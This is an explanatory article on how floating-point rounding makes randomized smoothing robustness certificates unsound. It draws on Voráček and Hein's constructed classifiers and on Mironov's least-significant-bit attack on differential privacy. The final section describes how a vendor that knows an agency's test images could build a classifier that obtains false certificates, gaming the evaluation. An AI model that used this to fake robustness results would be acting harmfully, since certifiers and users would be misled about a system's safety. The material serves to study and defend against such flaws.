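# Floating-point precision and the soundness of randomized smoothing certificates

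## What a smoothing certificate promises, and how computers round numbers

Randomized smoothing certifies that an image classifier will keep its answer when someone alters the image slightly. A program adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs a neural network on each one, and counts how often the network gives each label. If one label dominates, a theorem converts its count into a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can alter the majority label. The theorem assumes real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they must round most sums. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can break the guarantee. It gives a one-line function whose certificate covers an input with the opposite label, and proposes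 a replacement procedure for images that stays valid in floating-point arithmetic.

### Adversarial examples and certified radii

An attacker can usually change a correctly labelled picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network gives it a different label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Many defences worked in their inventors' tests but failed against stronger attacks. Adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and train it on the altered pictures, has held up better than most, but its users have no proof that every attack will fail, only evidence that certain attacks did.

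For a given input x, a certified defence returns a radius R and is meant to prove that every input within distance R of x gets the same label as x. Distance here is the Euclidean, or ℓ2, norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With intensities scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 intensity levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1000 pixels by 8 levels each, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). That paper is the source of the theorem and of the procedure that most later work follows.

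*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) calls a radius R around an input x sound if every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R has the same label as x, and complete if any larger radius would include an input with a different label. Exact methods return radii that are both sound and complete. Conservative methods return sound radii that may be smaller than necessary. The paper classes randomized smoothing as approximate because its radius depends on random draws and is sound with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small failure probability that the user sets in advance. A certification procedure is sound if, except with that stated probability, it never issues a false certificate, meaning a radius that contains a differently labelled input. Incompleteness only makes a certificate less useful, but someone relying on a false certificate would believe an input is safe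 when it isn't.

Jin and colleagues attach a condition to all of these categories, which is that the arithmetic behind the radius uses real numbers.

### The smoothed classifier and its theorem

Take any function F that maps an input to a label. This is the base classifier, in practice a neural network. The smoothed classifier built from it returns the label that F gives most often when the input carries Gaussian noise:

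g(x) = the class c that maximises P(F(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate of the image receives an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The user picks one σ for all inputs. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues measured 83% accuracy at σ = 0.12, with no certificates at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 66%, but they could correctly label and certify 22% of the images at radius 1.0.

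The certificate is about g. The base classifier F may be as fragile as any other network, and nothing in the method repairs it.

The theorem, in its two-class form, runs as follows. Suppose that F returns class A with probability at least p under the noise, and that p is greater than ½. Then g returns A at every point x + δ with

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If F returns A on 84% of the noisy copies, the radius is about one σ, and at 97.7% it is two σ. The radius grows without limit as p approaches 1, though slowly.

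The proof is easiest to follow as a game against an opponent who chooses F. For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy images form two clouds of the same shape, a clean one centred on x and a shifted one centred on x + δ. The premise requires the opponent to give label A to at least a share p of the clean cloud, but the opponent wants label A to cover as little of the shifted cloud as possible. If label A covers less than half of the shifted cloud, the smoothed label flips and the certificate is false.

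Each point z that the opponent labels A adds to A's share of the clean cloud, which must reach p, in proportion to that cloud's density at z. It also adds to A's share of the shifted cloud, which the opponent wants to keep small, in proportion to the shifted density at z. The opponent therefore starts with the points where the ratio of shifted density to clean density is lowest and works upward until the clean share reaches p. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, this ratio is exp(δᵀz/σ² + b) for some constant b, so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The points labelled A therefore form a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and no other F that meets the required share gives A a smaller share of the shifted cloud. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart at a fixed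 rate of false alarms.

Since the worst case is a half-space, only distance perpendicular to its boundary matters. The boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for the half-space to contain a share p of the clean cloud. The shifted centre is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the half-space contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted cloud. This share stays above ½ until the shifted centre reaches the boundary at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p).

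The half-space classifier is a permissible F, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The bound is exact for linear classifiers, because smoothing leaves their labels unchanged and the certified radius equals the distance from x to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, the bound can be far too small. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed label is the same everywhere, so the true radius is infinite, but the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

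A slightly more general version for many classes also uses an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up class, and gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that this radius is never smaller than the simpler one and can be positive even when p_A is below ½. But it requires confidence bounds on several probabilities at once, and they argue that some earlier work divided the failure probability among those bounds incorrectly. The simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(p) avoids this issue by treating all classes other than A as one class.

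The method became popular because the theorem places no condition on F. Other certification methods of the time required the network to have a particular structure, such as a known type of activation function or a small Lipschitz constant (a cap on how fast the output can change), and they struggled with large networks. Smoothing only requires running F on inputs and reading off the labels. With it, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the images they tested from ImageNet, a much larger photographic dataset, at radius 0.5, and in 2022 Voráček and Hein still described it as the only certification method that scaled to that dataset. But because the theorem covers every F, the guarantee must hold even for functions someone designed in bad faith, and a false certificate for a strange F still violates it.

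Voráček and Hein do mention one requirement, that the output of F must not depend on earlier calls. A function that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on would receive a large certified radius for class 0 if the samples were counted during those first million calls, but its later outputs would contradict the certificate.

### From samples to a radius

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the standard procedure estimates it. With the settings that Cohen and colleagues used, it goes like this:

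1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run F on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate A.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them F labels A.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Guessing the label needs few samples because, in practice, F tends to return one class most of the time. Step 2 draws new samples because reusing those from step 1 would overestimate the winning label's share on average, since a label is more likely to win when it is overrepresented by chance. If step 1 picks the wrong label, that label's count in step 2 will usually be low, and the procedure will abstain.

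For step 3, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Suppose k of n samples came out as A. The bound is the value of p at which the probability of getting k or more is exactly α. Any smaller p would make a count that high even less likely. Because the calculation uses the exact binomial distribution rather than an approximation, the failure probability is at most α for every n and every true p.

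The best case is the easiest to work out. If all 100,000 samples agree, the probability of that result is p to the power 100,000, and setting it equal to 0.001 gives

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.81, so the certified radius is about 3.81σ, which is the maximum at these settings for any input and any network. This ceiling explains why certified accuracy in published results declines gently as the radius grows and then drops to zero. At σ = 0.12 the ceiling is about 0.46, which is why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was zero at radius 0.5.

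The maximum certifiable radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 10⁵ samples, which is the right order of magnitude; the formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million. Voráček and Hein report that 99,900 agreeing samples out of 100,000 are enough for a radius of 3 at σ = 1, so a hundred disagreeing samples reduce the radius by about a fifth compared with unanimous agreement. About 50,500 agreeing samples out of 100,000 are enough to establish that A has the majority.

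Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound that can be computed in one line of code. For n independent quantities between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²n). Setting this equal to α and solving gives t = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), which is about 0.0059 for the usual settings. Subtracting t from the observed share gives the lower bound on p. This t is the same for every observed share, although a share near 1 leaves little room for chance variation. The radius is also very sensitive to small changes in p near 1. With 100,000 agreeing samples and σ = 0.5, Hoeffding gives a radius of 1.26, while Clopper–Pearson gives 1.9. Both radii are valid for the same count. Voráček and Hein use the weaker bound in their main demonstration to keep the code short.

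### What the failure probability covers

The number α accounts for bad luck in sampling. If F labels 99% of all possible noisy copies as A, a batch of 100,000 might by chance contain so many of them that the computed radius is too large. With α = 0.001, this happens for at most one certificate in a thousand on average. The limit applies to each certificate separately, so it allows an average of up to ten such failures over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. This is why Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracy.

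Every part of this calculation assumes that the noisy copies come from N(x, σ²I), but on a computer they come from a different distribution. A routine turns random bits into numbers that only approximate a normal distribution, and the program adds those numbers to the image and rounds each sum. The network then rounds again at every layer, and the final evaluation of Φ⁻¹ also involves rounding. Jin and colleagues therefore distinguish the ideal radius R from the radius that an implementation computes, which can be larger.

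Changing α does not fix this. The Clopper–Pearson bound is still valid for how often F returns A on the copies the computer generates, but the theorem relates two Gaussian distributions, and the computer sampled from neither. Drawing ten times as many samples would tighten the bound without bringing the sampled distribution any closer to the one in the proof. A certificate can therefore fail for two unrelated reasons, an unlucky sample or floating-point arithmetic, and the 0.1% reported with the radius covers only the unlucky sample.

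Rounding errors are small, but whether the arithmetic part is negligible depends on how the rounding works.

### How a computer stores and adds numbers

Goldberg, in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, remarked that many people consider the subject esoteric even though almost every programming language has a floating-point type. The idea is scientific notation in base two. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand (also called the mantissa), and its value is

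± 1.d₁d₂d₃… × 2^e,

where the d's are binary digits. The leading 1 is always there, so the computer doesn't store it. The IEEE 754 standard fixes how many bits each part receives. Voráček and Hein add an 8-bit format of their own, far too coarse for real use, because its sums are short enough to check by hand.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Gap between 1 and the next number |
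|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit example | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| Half precision | 16 | 5 | 10 | about 0.001 |
| Single precision | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Double precision | 64 | 11 | 52 | about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the numbers. Between one power of two and the next, a format always has the same number of values, 2²³ in single precision. The interval from 2 to 4 is twice as long as the interval from 1 to 2, so its values are twice as far apart, and the gap doubles again from 4 to 8. In the other direction the gap halves. In single precision it is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ between ½ and 1, and the values are extremely dense close to zero. In half precision the gap reaches 2 at 2048, so the format cannot represent 2049.

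Rounding affects pixel values even before any noise is added. Image files usually store each colour channel of a pixel as an integer from 0 to 255, and programs divide by 255 to scale it to the range from 0 to 1. Of the 256 possible results, only 0 and 1 have a finite binary expansion, so the computer has to round the other 254.

Voráček and Hein write computer addition as ⊕ and computer subtraction as ⊖ to distinguish them from the exact operations. To add two numbers, the computer first rewrites the one with the smaller exponent so that both have the same exponent. It then adds the significands exactly and rounds the sum to the nearest value that the format can hold. If the sum lies halfway between two such values, it rounds to the one whose significand ends in 0.

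In the 8-bit format, −13 ⊕ 4.75 gives −8, although the exact sum is −8.25. In binary, −13 is −1.1010 × 2³ and 4.75 is 1.0011 × 2². With exponent 3, 4.75 becomes 0.10011 × 2³, which has five digits after the point. The exact sum, −1.00001 × 2³, also has five, but the format keeps only four. The sum lies halfway between −8 and −8.5 and is rounded to −8.

Digits can also disappear when the exponents are equal to begin with. Both 6.5 and 4.75 lie between 4 and 8, where the 8-bit format has a spacing of 0.25. Their exact sum is 11.25, which lies between 8 and 16, where the spacing is 0.5. The computer must choose between 11 and 11.5, and the tie rule selects 11. Now replace 4.75 with its neighbour 4.5. The exact sum is 11 and needs no rounding. So

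6.5 ⊕ 4.75 = 11 and 6.5 ⊕ 4.5 = 11.

Two different numbers added to 6.5 give the same answer, and anyone who sees only the 11 can't tell which of them went in.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In the 8-bit format, adding 2.375 to 3.75 and then adding 3.25 gives 9, but adding 3.75 to 3.25 and then adding 2.375 gives 9.5. So a program that subtracts a number and then adds it back may not get the original value.

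There is a further consequence of the two sums that both came to 11. A format has only finitely many values. If two of them lead to the same result when added to 6.5, then some other value must go without, and no number added to 6.5 can produce it. One such value is 2.125. To reach it from 6.5 one would have to add −4.375, which the 8-bit format can't represent, because between 4 and 8 it moves in steps of 0.25. The nearest available numbers are −4.5 and −4.25:

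6.5 ⊕ −4.5 = 2 and 6.5 ⊕ −4.25 = 2.25.

Adding a number below −4.5 to 6.5 gives 2 or less, and adding one above −4.25 gives 2.25 or more. The format can represent 2.125, but no number in the format can be added to 6.5 to produce it. The same is true of 2.375, which would require adding −4.125.

In the 8-bit format, noise can reach 2.125 from some starting points, for example as 2 ⊕ 0.125, but not from 6.5, so a noisy value of 2.125 rules out 6.5 as the starting point. In real arithmetic, Gaussian noise added to any x can land anywhere, and the proof of the smoothing theorem compares two distributions that cover the same space.

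## How rounding reveals where the noise was added

A base classifier receives only the noisy value, but that value can be enough to rule out a starting point, as 2.125 ruled out 6.5 in the 8-bit format. Voráček and Hein build a classifier on this fact. Its input is a single number x, and it has one fixed constant a:

F_a(x) = 1 if (x ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x, and 0 otherwise.

In exact arithmetic, the condition holds for every x, so F_a always returns 1, smoothing changes nothing, and a certificate of any size is correct. On a computer, rounding can make the condition fail.

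### A test for the starting point

Decimal arithmetic with three significant digits shows the effect. Let a = 0.824 and x = 0.0123. The exact value of x − a is −0.8117, which has four digits, so the computer rounds it to −0.812. Adding a gives 0.012, which differs from x, so F_a returns 0. If x = 0.012 instead, x − a is exactly −0.812. Adding a then recovers x, so F_a returns 1.

These answers match the values that noise can produce. Noise that takes 0.824 to about 0.012 must be close to −0.812, where three-digit numbers are 0.001 apart, so the sum can be 0.011, 0.012 or 0.013 but nothing in between. Near 0.012, the format's numbers are 0.0001 apart (0.0120, 0.0121, 0.0122 and so on), and noise added to 0 can produce all of them, because 0 ⊕ n = n. So 0.0123 could be a noisy copy of 0 but not of 0.824.

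F_a checks only one candidate for the noise, x ⊖ a. If adding it to a gives x, then x is reachable from a. If not, F_a returns 0, which is incorrect if some other noise value could have produced x. An old result about repeated addition and subtraction shows that this error almost never happens.

The result comes from work on a problem called drift. Suppose a computer with eight decimal digits always rounds ties upward. Adding 0.55555555 to 1.0000000 and subtracting it again gives 1.0000001. Doing the same to that result gives 1.0000002, and the number keeps growing. Knuth (1980), in *The Art of Computer Programming*, explains that rounding ties to an even last digit prevents this. Reiser and Knuth (1975), in *Evading the Drift in Floating-Point Addition*, proved that under such a rule

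(((n ⊕ a) ⊖ a) ⊕ a) ⊖ a = (n ⊕ a) ⊖ a

for all n and a, and that a shorter identity holds with rare exceptions:

((n ⊕ a) ⊖ a) ⊕ a = n ⊕ a.

F_a relies on the shorter identity. If x is a noisy copy of a, then x = n ⊕ a for some noise n, and substituting x for n ⊕ a in the identity gives (x ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x. So F_a returns 1 on practically every noisy copy of a.

One of Knuth's worked examples is an exception. With eight digits, let a = −0.23456785 and n = 1.2345679. Their exact sum is 1.00000005, a tie, which rounds to 1.0000000. Subtracting a gives another tie, which rounds to 1.2345678, and adding a back gives 0.99999995. F_a would therefore return 0 for 1.0000000, even though adding n to a produced that value. The workshop version of *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) puts the frequency of such cases at roughly one in 10⁸ random trials.

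A program could test exactly whether x is reachable from a. Voráček and Hein preferred the approximate test because it is short, and they take its simplicity as a hint that a similar effect might occur in standard networks.

### A radius of 1.26 around a point 0.82 from the other label

The demonstration is a program of about ten lines. It sets a = 210/255 (about 0.82), one of the 256 possible pixel intensities. It draws 100,000 noise values with σ = 0.5, adds the same draws to a and to 0, and counts how often F_a returns 1. The share is 1.0 at a and 0.46 at 0, so the smoothed classifier has label 1 at a and label 0 at 0.

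The 0.46 comes from the spacing of double-precision numbers, which the program uses. The noisy copies of 0 are the noise values, with all their digits. A noise value between 0.125 and 0.25 is a multiple of 2⁻⁵⁵. Subtracting a from it gives a number between −0.70 and −0.57, where the format only has multiples of 2⁻⁵³, so rounding leaves one value in four unchanged. For noise values from about 0.32 upward, the subtraction is exact and F_a always returns 1. The following account covers the whole range in this way, assuming that the last digits of the noise are evenly spread.

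| Noisy copy of 0 | Share of draws | Fraction labelled 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.32 | 25.9% | all | 25.9% |
| 0.25 to 0.32 | 5.0% | 1/2 | 2.5% |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 9.3% | 1/4 | 2.3% |
| −0.125 to 0.125 | 19.7% | 1/8 or less | 1.6% |
| −0.25 to −0.125 | 9.3% | 1/4 or 1/8 | 1.7% |
| −0.5 to −0.25 | 15.0% | 1/4 | 3.7% |
| −1 to −0.5 | 13.6% | 1/2 | 6.8% |
| below −1 | 2.3% | about 4/5 | 1.8% |

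The contributions add up to 46.3%, which matches the program's result. Sampling error does not explain the label at 0 either, because Hoeffding's allowance for 100,000 samples is 0.0059, and adding that to 0.46 leaves it well below ½.

The program then computes the certificate at a. All 100,000 samples agree, so Hoeffding's lower bound on the share is 1 − 0.0059 = 0.9941, and

radius = σΦ⁻¹(0.9941) = 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26.

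The Clopper–Pearson bound would give a radius of 1.9. The point 0 lies at distance 0.82, far inside both radii, but has the other label, so the certificate is false.

The proof can also be used to measure how badly the theorem fails here. If at least 99.41% of the noisy copies of the point a have label 1, then the share with label 1 at a point 0.82 (1.65σ) away should be at least Φ(2.52 − 1.65), or about 81%. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, it should be at least 98%, but the program finds 46%.

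The trick doesn't require F_a to return 1 for essentially every noisy copy of the certified point. Voráček and Hein keep a = 210/255 inside the classifier but certify the point 200/255. Both numbers lie between ½ and 1, so noise added to either loses mostly the same digits. By the accounting used in the table, about 96% of the noisy copies of 200/255 get label 1, which is enough for a radius of about 0.87 even with Hoeffding's bound. That radius covers every pixel intensity from 0 to 1, yet the smoothed label at 0 is 0.

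Voráček and Hein checked the example in single and in double precision, but warn that it will probably fail if a program mixes the two. For instance, if the program prepares the noisy value and a in single precision and then converts them to double, the extra digits mean that subtracting a and adding it back almost never changes the value. F_a then returns 1 nearly everywhere.

### Why more samples do not help

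Bad luck in sampling does not explain the false certificate, even though the procedure allows a failure probability of 0.001. For a radius of 0.82 to be correct, the true share at a would have to be about 95%. At that rate, the chance that all 100,000 samples would get label 1 is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

More samples make the certificate worse. With a million samples, all in agreement, the radius would rise to 1.45 under Hoeffding's bound and to about 2.17 under Clopper–Pearson, while the share at 0 would stay at 46%.

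If a program could add exact Gaussian noise to a and round only the final sum to the nearest double-precision number, the noisy copies would include the fine-grained values near 0 that floating-point noise can't reach from a. F_a would return 0 for most of these values. By the accounting from the table, recentred on a, about 88% of the copies would get label 1. The corresponding radius is about 0.59, which is too small to reach 0 from a, so there would be no contradiction. The theorem requires this 88% share, but the real program's samples estimate a share of practically 1, however many it draws.

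### The precedent in differential privacy

Researchers in another field had met the same problem a decade earlier. Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a database without exposing the people in it. The system adds random noise to each answer, and the noise must be large enough that the answer would have been nearly as likely if any one person's record had been different. Formally, for two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible answers,

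P(answer on D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(answer on D′ is in S).

A small ε means strong privacy. The definition implies that every answer possible for D is also possible for D′, so no answer from D can rule out D′. Randomized smoothing grew out of differential privacy, and its guarantee is similar because both compare the distributions of a noisy quantity around two nearby centres.

Noise added for privacy usually follows the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides at a rate set by a scale λ. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that the lowest digits of the noisy answer can reveal the value the noise was meant to hide. In one of his examples, the true answer is 0 for one database and 1 for the other, and λ is 3. A published answer of 1.5 + 2·2⁻⁵² is possible only if the true answer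 was 1, and 1.5 + 3·2⁻⁵² only if it was 0. Mironov calls such outputs "smoking gun" evidence. For these two databases and every λ he tried up to 3, a single published answer had at least a 35% chance of revealing which database it came from.

Adding more noise didn't help much. With λ = 10⁶ and true counts of 100 and 101, one answer should in theory change an observer's odds by a factor of at most about 1.000001, but it ruled out the wrong database almost 40% of the time. Mironov used this against PINQ, a query system built for differential privacy. He asked how many records began with each possible character, discarded the counts that the low digits ruled out, and repeated the process with longer and longer prefixes. In fewer than 1,000 queries, he reconstructed a database of 18,000 records with a total ε below 10⁻⁶. By his account, the three other general-purpose systems available at the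 time had the same weakness.

*Are We There Yet?* (2021), a later study of attacks on privacy systems, credits Mironov as the first to discuss the problem. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) describes the resulting privacy failures as catastrophic.

In both the privacy attack and the false certificate, the support of the noisy value (the set of values it can take) depends on the centre. In Mironov's case, an observer works out the centre from the published number. In Voráček and Hein's case, the base classifier detects the centre from the noisy input and changes its label accordingly. The privacy guarantee breaks more easily, because a single answer that is possible for one database and impossible for the other violates the privacy definition, whereas a certificate becomes false only when the label changes on enough noisy copies to alter the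 majority.

Voráček and Hein point out another difference: Mironov's example also exploits flaws in the sampler. The textbook method for Laplace noise draws a number U between 0 and 1, takes its logarithm and multiplies by λ. Common libraries draw U from an evenly spaced grid, so the computed logarithm repeats some values and skips others. The noise therefore has gaps even before the addition, and adding it to 0 puts them in different places than adding it to 1. F_a works without such flaws because the rounding in the addition is enough.

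But Mironov also noticed that addition alone can reveal the true answer. He considered a repaired sampler that can produce every double-precision number, with λ = 1 and possible true answers of 0 and 1. If the true answer is 0, the published value falls between 0 and ½ about 20% of the time, and at least half of those values are not multiples of 2⁻⁵³. If the true answer is 1, reaching that interval takes noise between −1 and −½, where every double is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, so the published value is also a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. When the true answer is 0, at least one published value in ten therefore rules out 1, even with a flawless sampler. F_a works the same way, but with Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise.

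Mironov found that rounding the noise before adding it can make the privacy leak worse. If the noise comes in multiples of 2⁻³² and the two true answers differ by 2⁻³³, the two sets of possible outputs have no value in common. His remedy rounds the sum of the answer and the noise to a grid with spacing close to λ, and the grid is the same for every database. He proved that a carefully implemented version satisfies differential privacy in floating-point arithmetic.

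## False certificates for image classifiers

The function F_a tests a single number. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Smoothing adds separate noise to every number, so the same test works on images, and each extra number is another chance to rule out a starting point.

### From one pixel value to a stored set of images

Voráček and Hein begin with a classifier that looks at one position i in the list and ignores the rest of the picture:

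F_{a,i}(x) = 1 if (x_i ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x_i, and 0 otherwise.

The false certificate for single numbers applies unchanged to images when a = 210/255. Lowering the value at position i from 210/255 to 0 flips the smoothed label regardless of the rest of the image, even though the change is well within the certified radius.

A much smaller change is enough if the classifier applies the test at every position. Let a now stand for a whole image with values a₁, a₂ and so on:

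G_a(x) = 1 if (x_i ⊖ a_i) ⊕ a_i = x_i at every position i, and 0 otherwise.

If x is a noisy copy of a, all 3072 tests succeed almost every time. The certified radius around a is therefore 3.81 at σ = 1, the maximum for 100,000 samples. If x is a noisy copy of some other image, one failed test is enough for G_a to return 0.

Voráček and Hein tried this on every image a in the CIFAR-10 test set. They raised the value at each of 512 random positions by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The altered image is √512/255 ≈ 0.089 from the original, less than a fortieth of the certified radius. By the theorem, G_a should still return 1 on at least 99.99% of the altered image's noisy copies. It returned 1 on at most 20% of them, so random changes were enough to flip the smoothed label.

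The test at each position can be very weak. If it fails on only 0.31% of the noisy values at each changed position, all 512 tests succeed about 20% of the time, because 0.9969⁵¹² ≈ 0.2.

It may seem odd that the test can notice a step of 1/255 at all. The numbers near 0 are much more closely spaced than those near 210/255, but 210/255 and its neighbour 211/255 lie in a region with a single spacing. They differ in their last digits, and some noise values leave those digits intact. In decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, the two intensities are 0.824 and 0.827. Noise between −1 and −1.82 comes in steps of 0.01, so it cannot change the third decimal place of what it is added to in any way that depends on the draw:

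0.824 ⊕ −1.25 = −0.426 and 0.827 ⊕ −1.25 = −0.423.

Adding any noise value in that range to 0.824 gives a number ending in 6, and adding it to 0.827 gives a number ending in 3. The test for 0.824 fails on −0.423. Subtracting 0.824 gives −1.247, which rounds to −1.25, and adding 0.824 back gives −0.426 instead of −0.423.

The surviving binary digit can only be 0 or 1, so neighbouring intensities often share it, and noise in this range then does not reveal the change. With 512 changed positions, the digit differs at enough of them to reveal it. If the stored value is 0 (black), subtracting it and adding it back changes nothing, so the test at that position always succeeds.

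The last step is to store a whole set A of images and accept a match with any of them:

H_A(x) = 1 if G_a(x) = 1 for at least one image a in A, and 0 otherwise.

When A is the entire CIFAR-10 test set, the standard procedure certifies large radii around all 10,000 images, but random changes of one intensity level still flip the label.

Voráček and Hein remark that a standard network can compute H_A using only linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Linear layers can add and subtract constants, and pairs of ReLUs can produce the absolute values, minima and maxima that the comparisons require. The network's weights would include the stored images.

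### Perfect certified accuracy on 1000 images

H_A recognises stored images but gives them all the same label. To build a classifier that also gets the labels right, Voráček and Hein turn CIFAR-10 into a two-class problem. Class 0 combines the first five of the ten original classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer), and class 1 combines the other five. Write X₀ and X₁ for the stored test images of each class. Their classifier M applies three rules in order:

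1. If H for the set X₁ returns 1, so that x looks like a noisy copy of a stored class 1 image, return 1.
2. Otherwise, if H for the set X₀ returns 1, return 0.
3. Otherwise, return 1 if the first value in the list is above 127/255, and 0 if it isn't.

Their Proposition 4.1 states that the standard procedure gives such a classifier a certified accuracy of 100% on the first 1000 CIFAR-10 test images, at radius 3 and with failure probability 0.001, while every one of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. The noise level is σ = 1. (The paper also describes the set as the first 500 images of each merged class, which need not be the same 1000, but the construction works for either.)

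A single perturbation defeats all 1000 certificates, apart from one sign. It lowers every value except the first by 1/255. It moves the first value by 240/255, upward for images of class 0 and downward for images of class 1. Its length is

√(240² + 3071 × 1²) / 255 = √60,671 / 255 ≈ 0.966.

Lowering the 3071 values moves the image a distance of only 0.22 on its own, but the image then no longer matches the stored one. M therefore applies rule 3, and the large change to the first value decides the outcome. For an image of class 0, the first value is now at least 240/255, so after noise with σ = 1 it stays above 127/255 with probability at least Φ(113/255), or about 67%. For an image of class 1, the first value is now at most 15/255, and rule 3 returns 0 at least 67% of the time. In both cases, M returns the wrong label about twice as often as the right one.

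As written, the perturbation can push values below 0 or above 1, which no image file can hold. The counterexample is still valid because the certificate covers those points too. A realistic attacker could also clip the result to the permitted range. Clipping cancels the one-level change only where the stored value is 0, and the test always succeeds there anyway. The first value still ends up at 240/255 or more, or at 15/255 or less. The clipped picture is an ordinary image, one level darker than the original, with a strong change to one colour channel of one pixel.

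The evidence for the proposition is a computation. A radius of 3 allows a hundred wrong answers per image. M needs some of that allowance because Reiser and Knuth's shorter identity has rare exceptions. The 3 × 10⁸ tests on 100,000 noisy copies would produce about three of them.

Voráček and Hein put the running time at about a day on a 64-core machine and consider 100 noisy copies per image enough for a demonstration. Even if the classifier gives all 100 copies the same label, the radius certified using the Clopper–Pearson bound is only 1.5, rather than 3. That is still well above 0.966, so a run with 100 copies per image would also produce false certificates.

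### How fragile the construction is

Like the example with F_a, the false certificates require every step to use the same precision, including the division of the stored integers by 255. Mixing precisions would visibly break the trick. If M runs in double precision on noisy images prepared in single precision, nearly every test succeeds, rule 1 accepts everything, and M labels every image 1. If a program instead adds the noise in double precision and rounds the sum to single precision for M, the sums contain fine digits that single-precision noise could not have produced, so nearly every match fails. M then decides by the first value alone, and no certified radius can exceed about 0.5.

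M is also useless as a classifier, because outside its 1000 stored images it classifies a picture by one colour value in one pixel. Voráček and Hein chose each part of it to make the certificates fail. The construction proves that the standard procedure can issue false certificates for real images, but it doesn't show how often this happens with networks that were not designed to fail.

### A vendor who knows the test images

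Voráček and Hein imagine a company with a reason to produce false certificates deliberately. It must show a certification agency how robust its classifier is, and it already knows the agency's test images. They compare the danger to the diesel scandal, in which car manufacturers detected the laboratory test and faked better emission values.

The company could combine M with an ordinary neural network. Let m(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that M labels 1. This share is close to 0 or 1 near a stored image, and rule 3 keeps it between about 0.31 and 0.69 for other images. Voráček and Hein suggest using M where m(x) is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the neural network everywhere else. The combined product would have M's certificates on the test set and behave normally on all other inputs.

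Their description is only a sketch, and one detail needs changing. The standard procedure gives the company's function only noisy copies of x, so the function cannot look up m(x). A simpler option is to replace rule 3 with the neural network. A noisy copy that matches a stored image then gets the stored label, and the network labels everything else. If the network misclassifies a test image under noise, the combined classifier labels it correctly, with a certified radius of 3 or more, but changing a few hundred positions by one level each brings back the network's wrong label.

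This works only if the company has exact copies of the test images, which it does when the agency uses a public benchmark such as CIFAR-10 or when a private test set leaks. The stored list is useless for new images. An agency could also keep a public test set and change a few hundred values in each image by one level before certification. This would break the matches without visibly altering the images.

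With a leaked test set, the company could also cheat more crudely, without exploiting rounding errors, by giving each noisy copy the label of the nearest stored image. The certificates would then be true, with radii of up to about half the distance to the nearest stored image of the other class, but they wouldn't show how well the classifier performs on new images. Exploiting rounding errors lets the product behave normally on any input that differs even slightly from the stored one, but anyone can refute the resulting certificate with a nearby counterexample.

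The agency must also use the standard procedure, in a precision that the company can predict. Voráček and Hein report that with the sound procedure, the certified radii for M would no longer reach the universal perturbation. They estimate that the sound procedure adds almost no computation for images, so an agency that knows of the problem has little reason to keep using the standard one.

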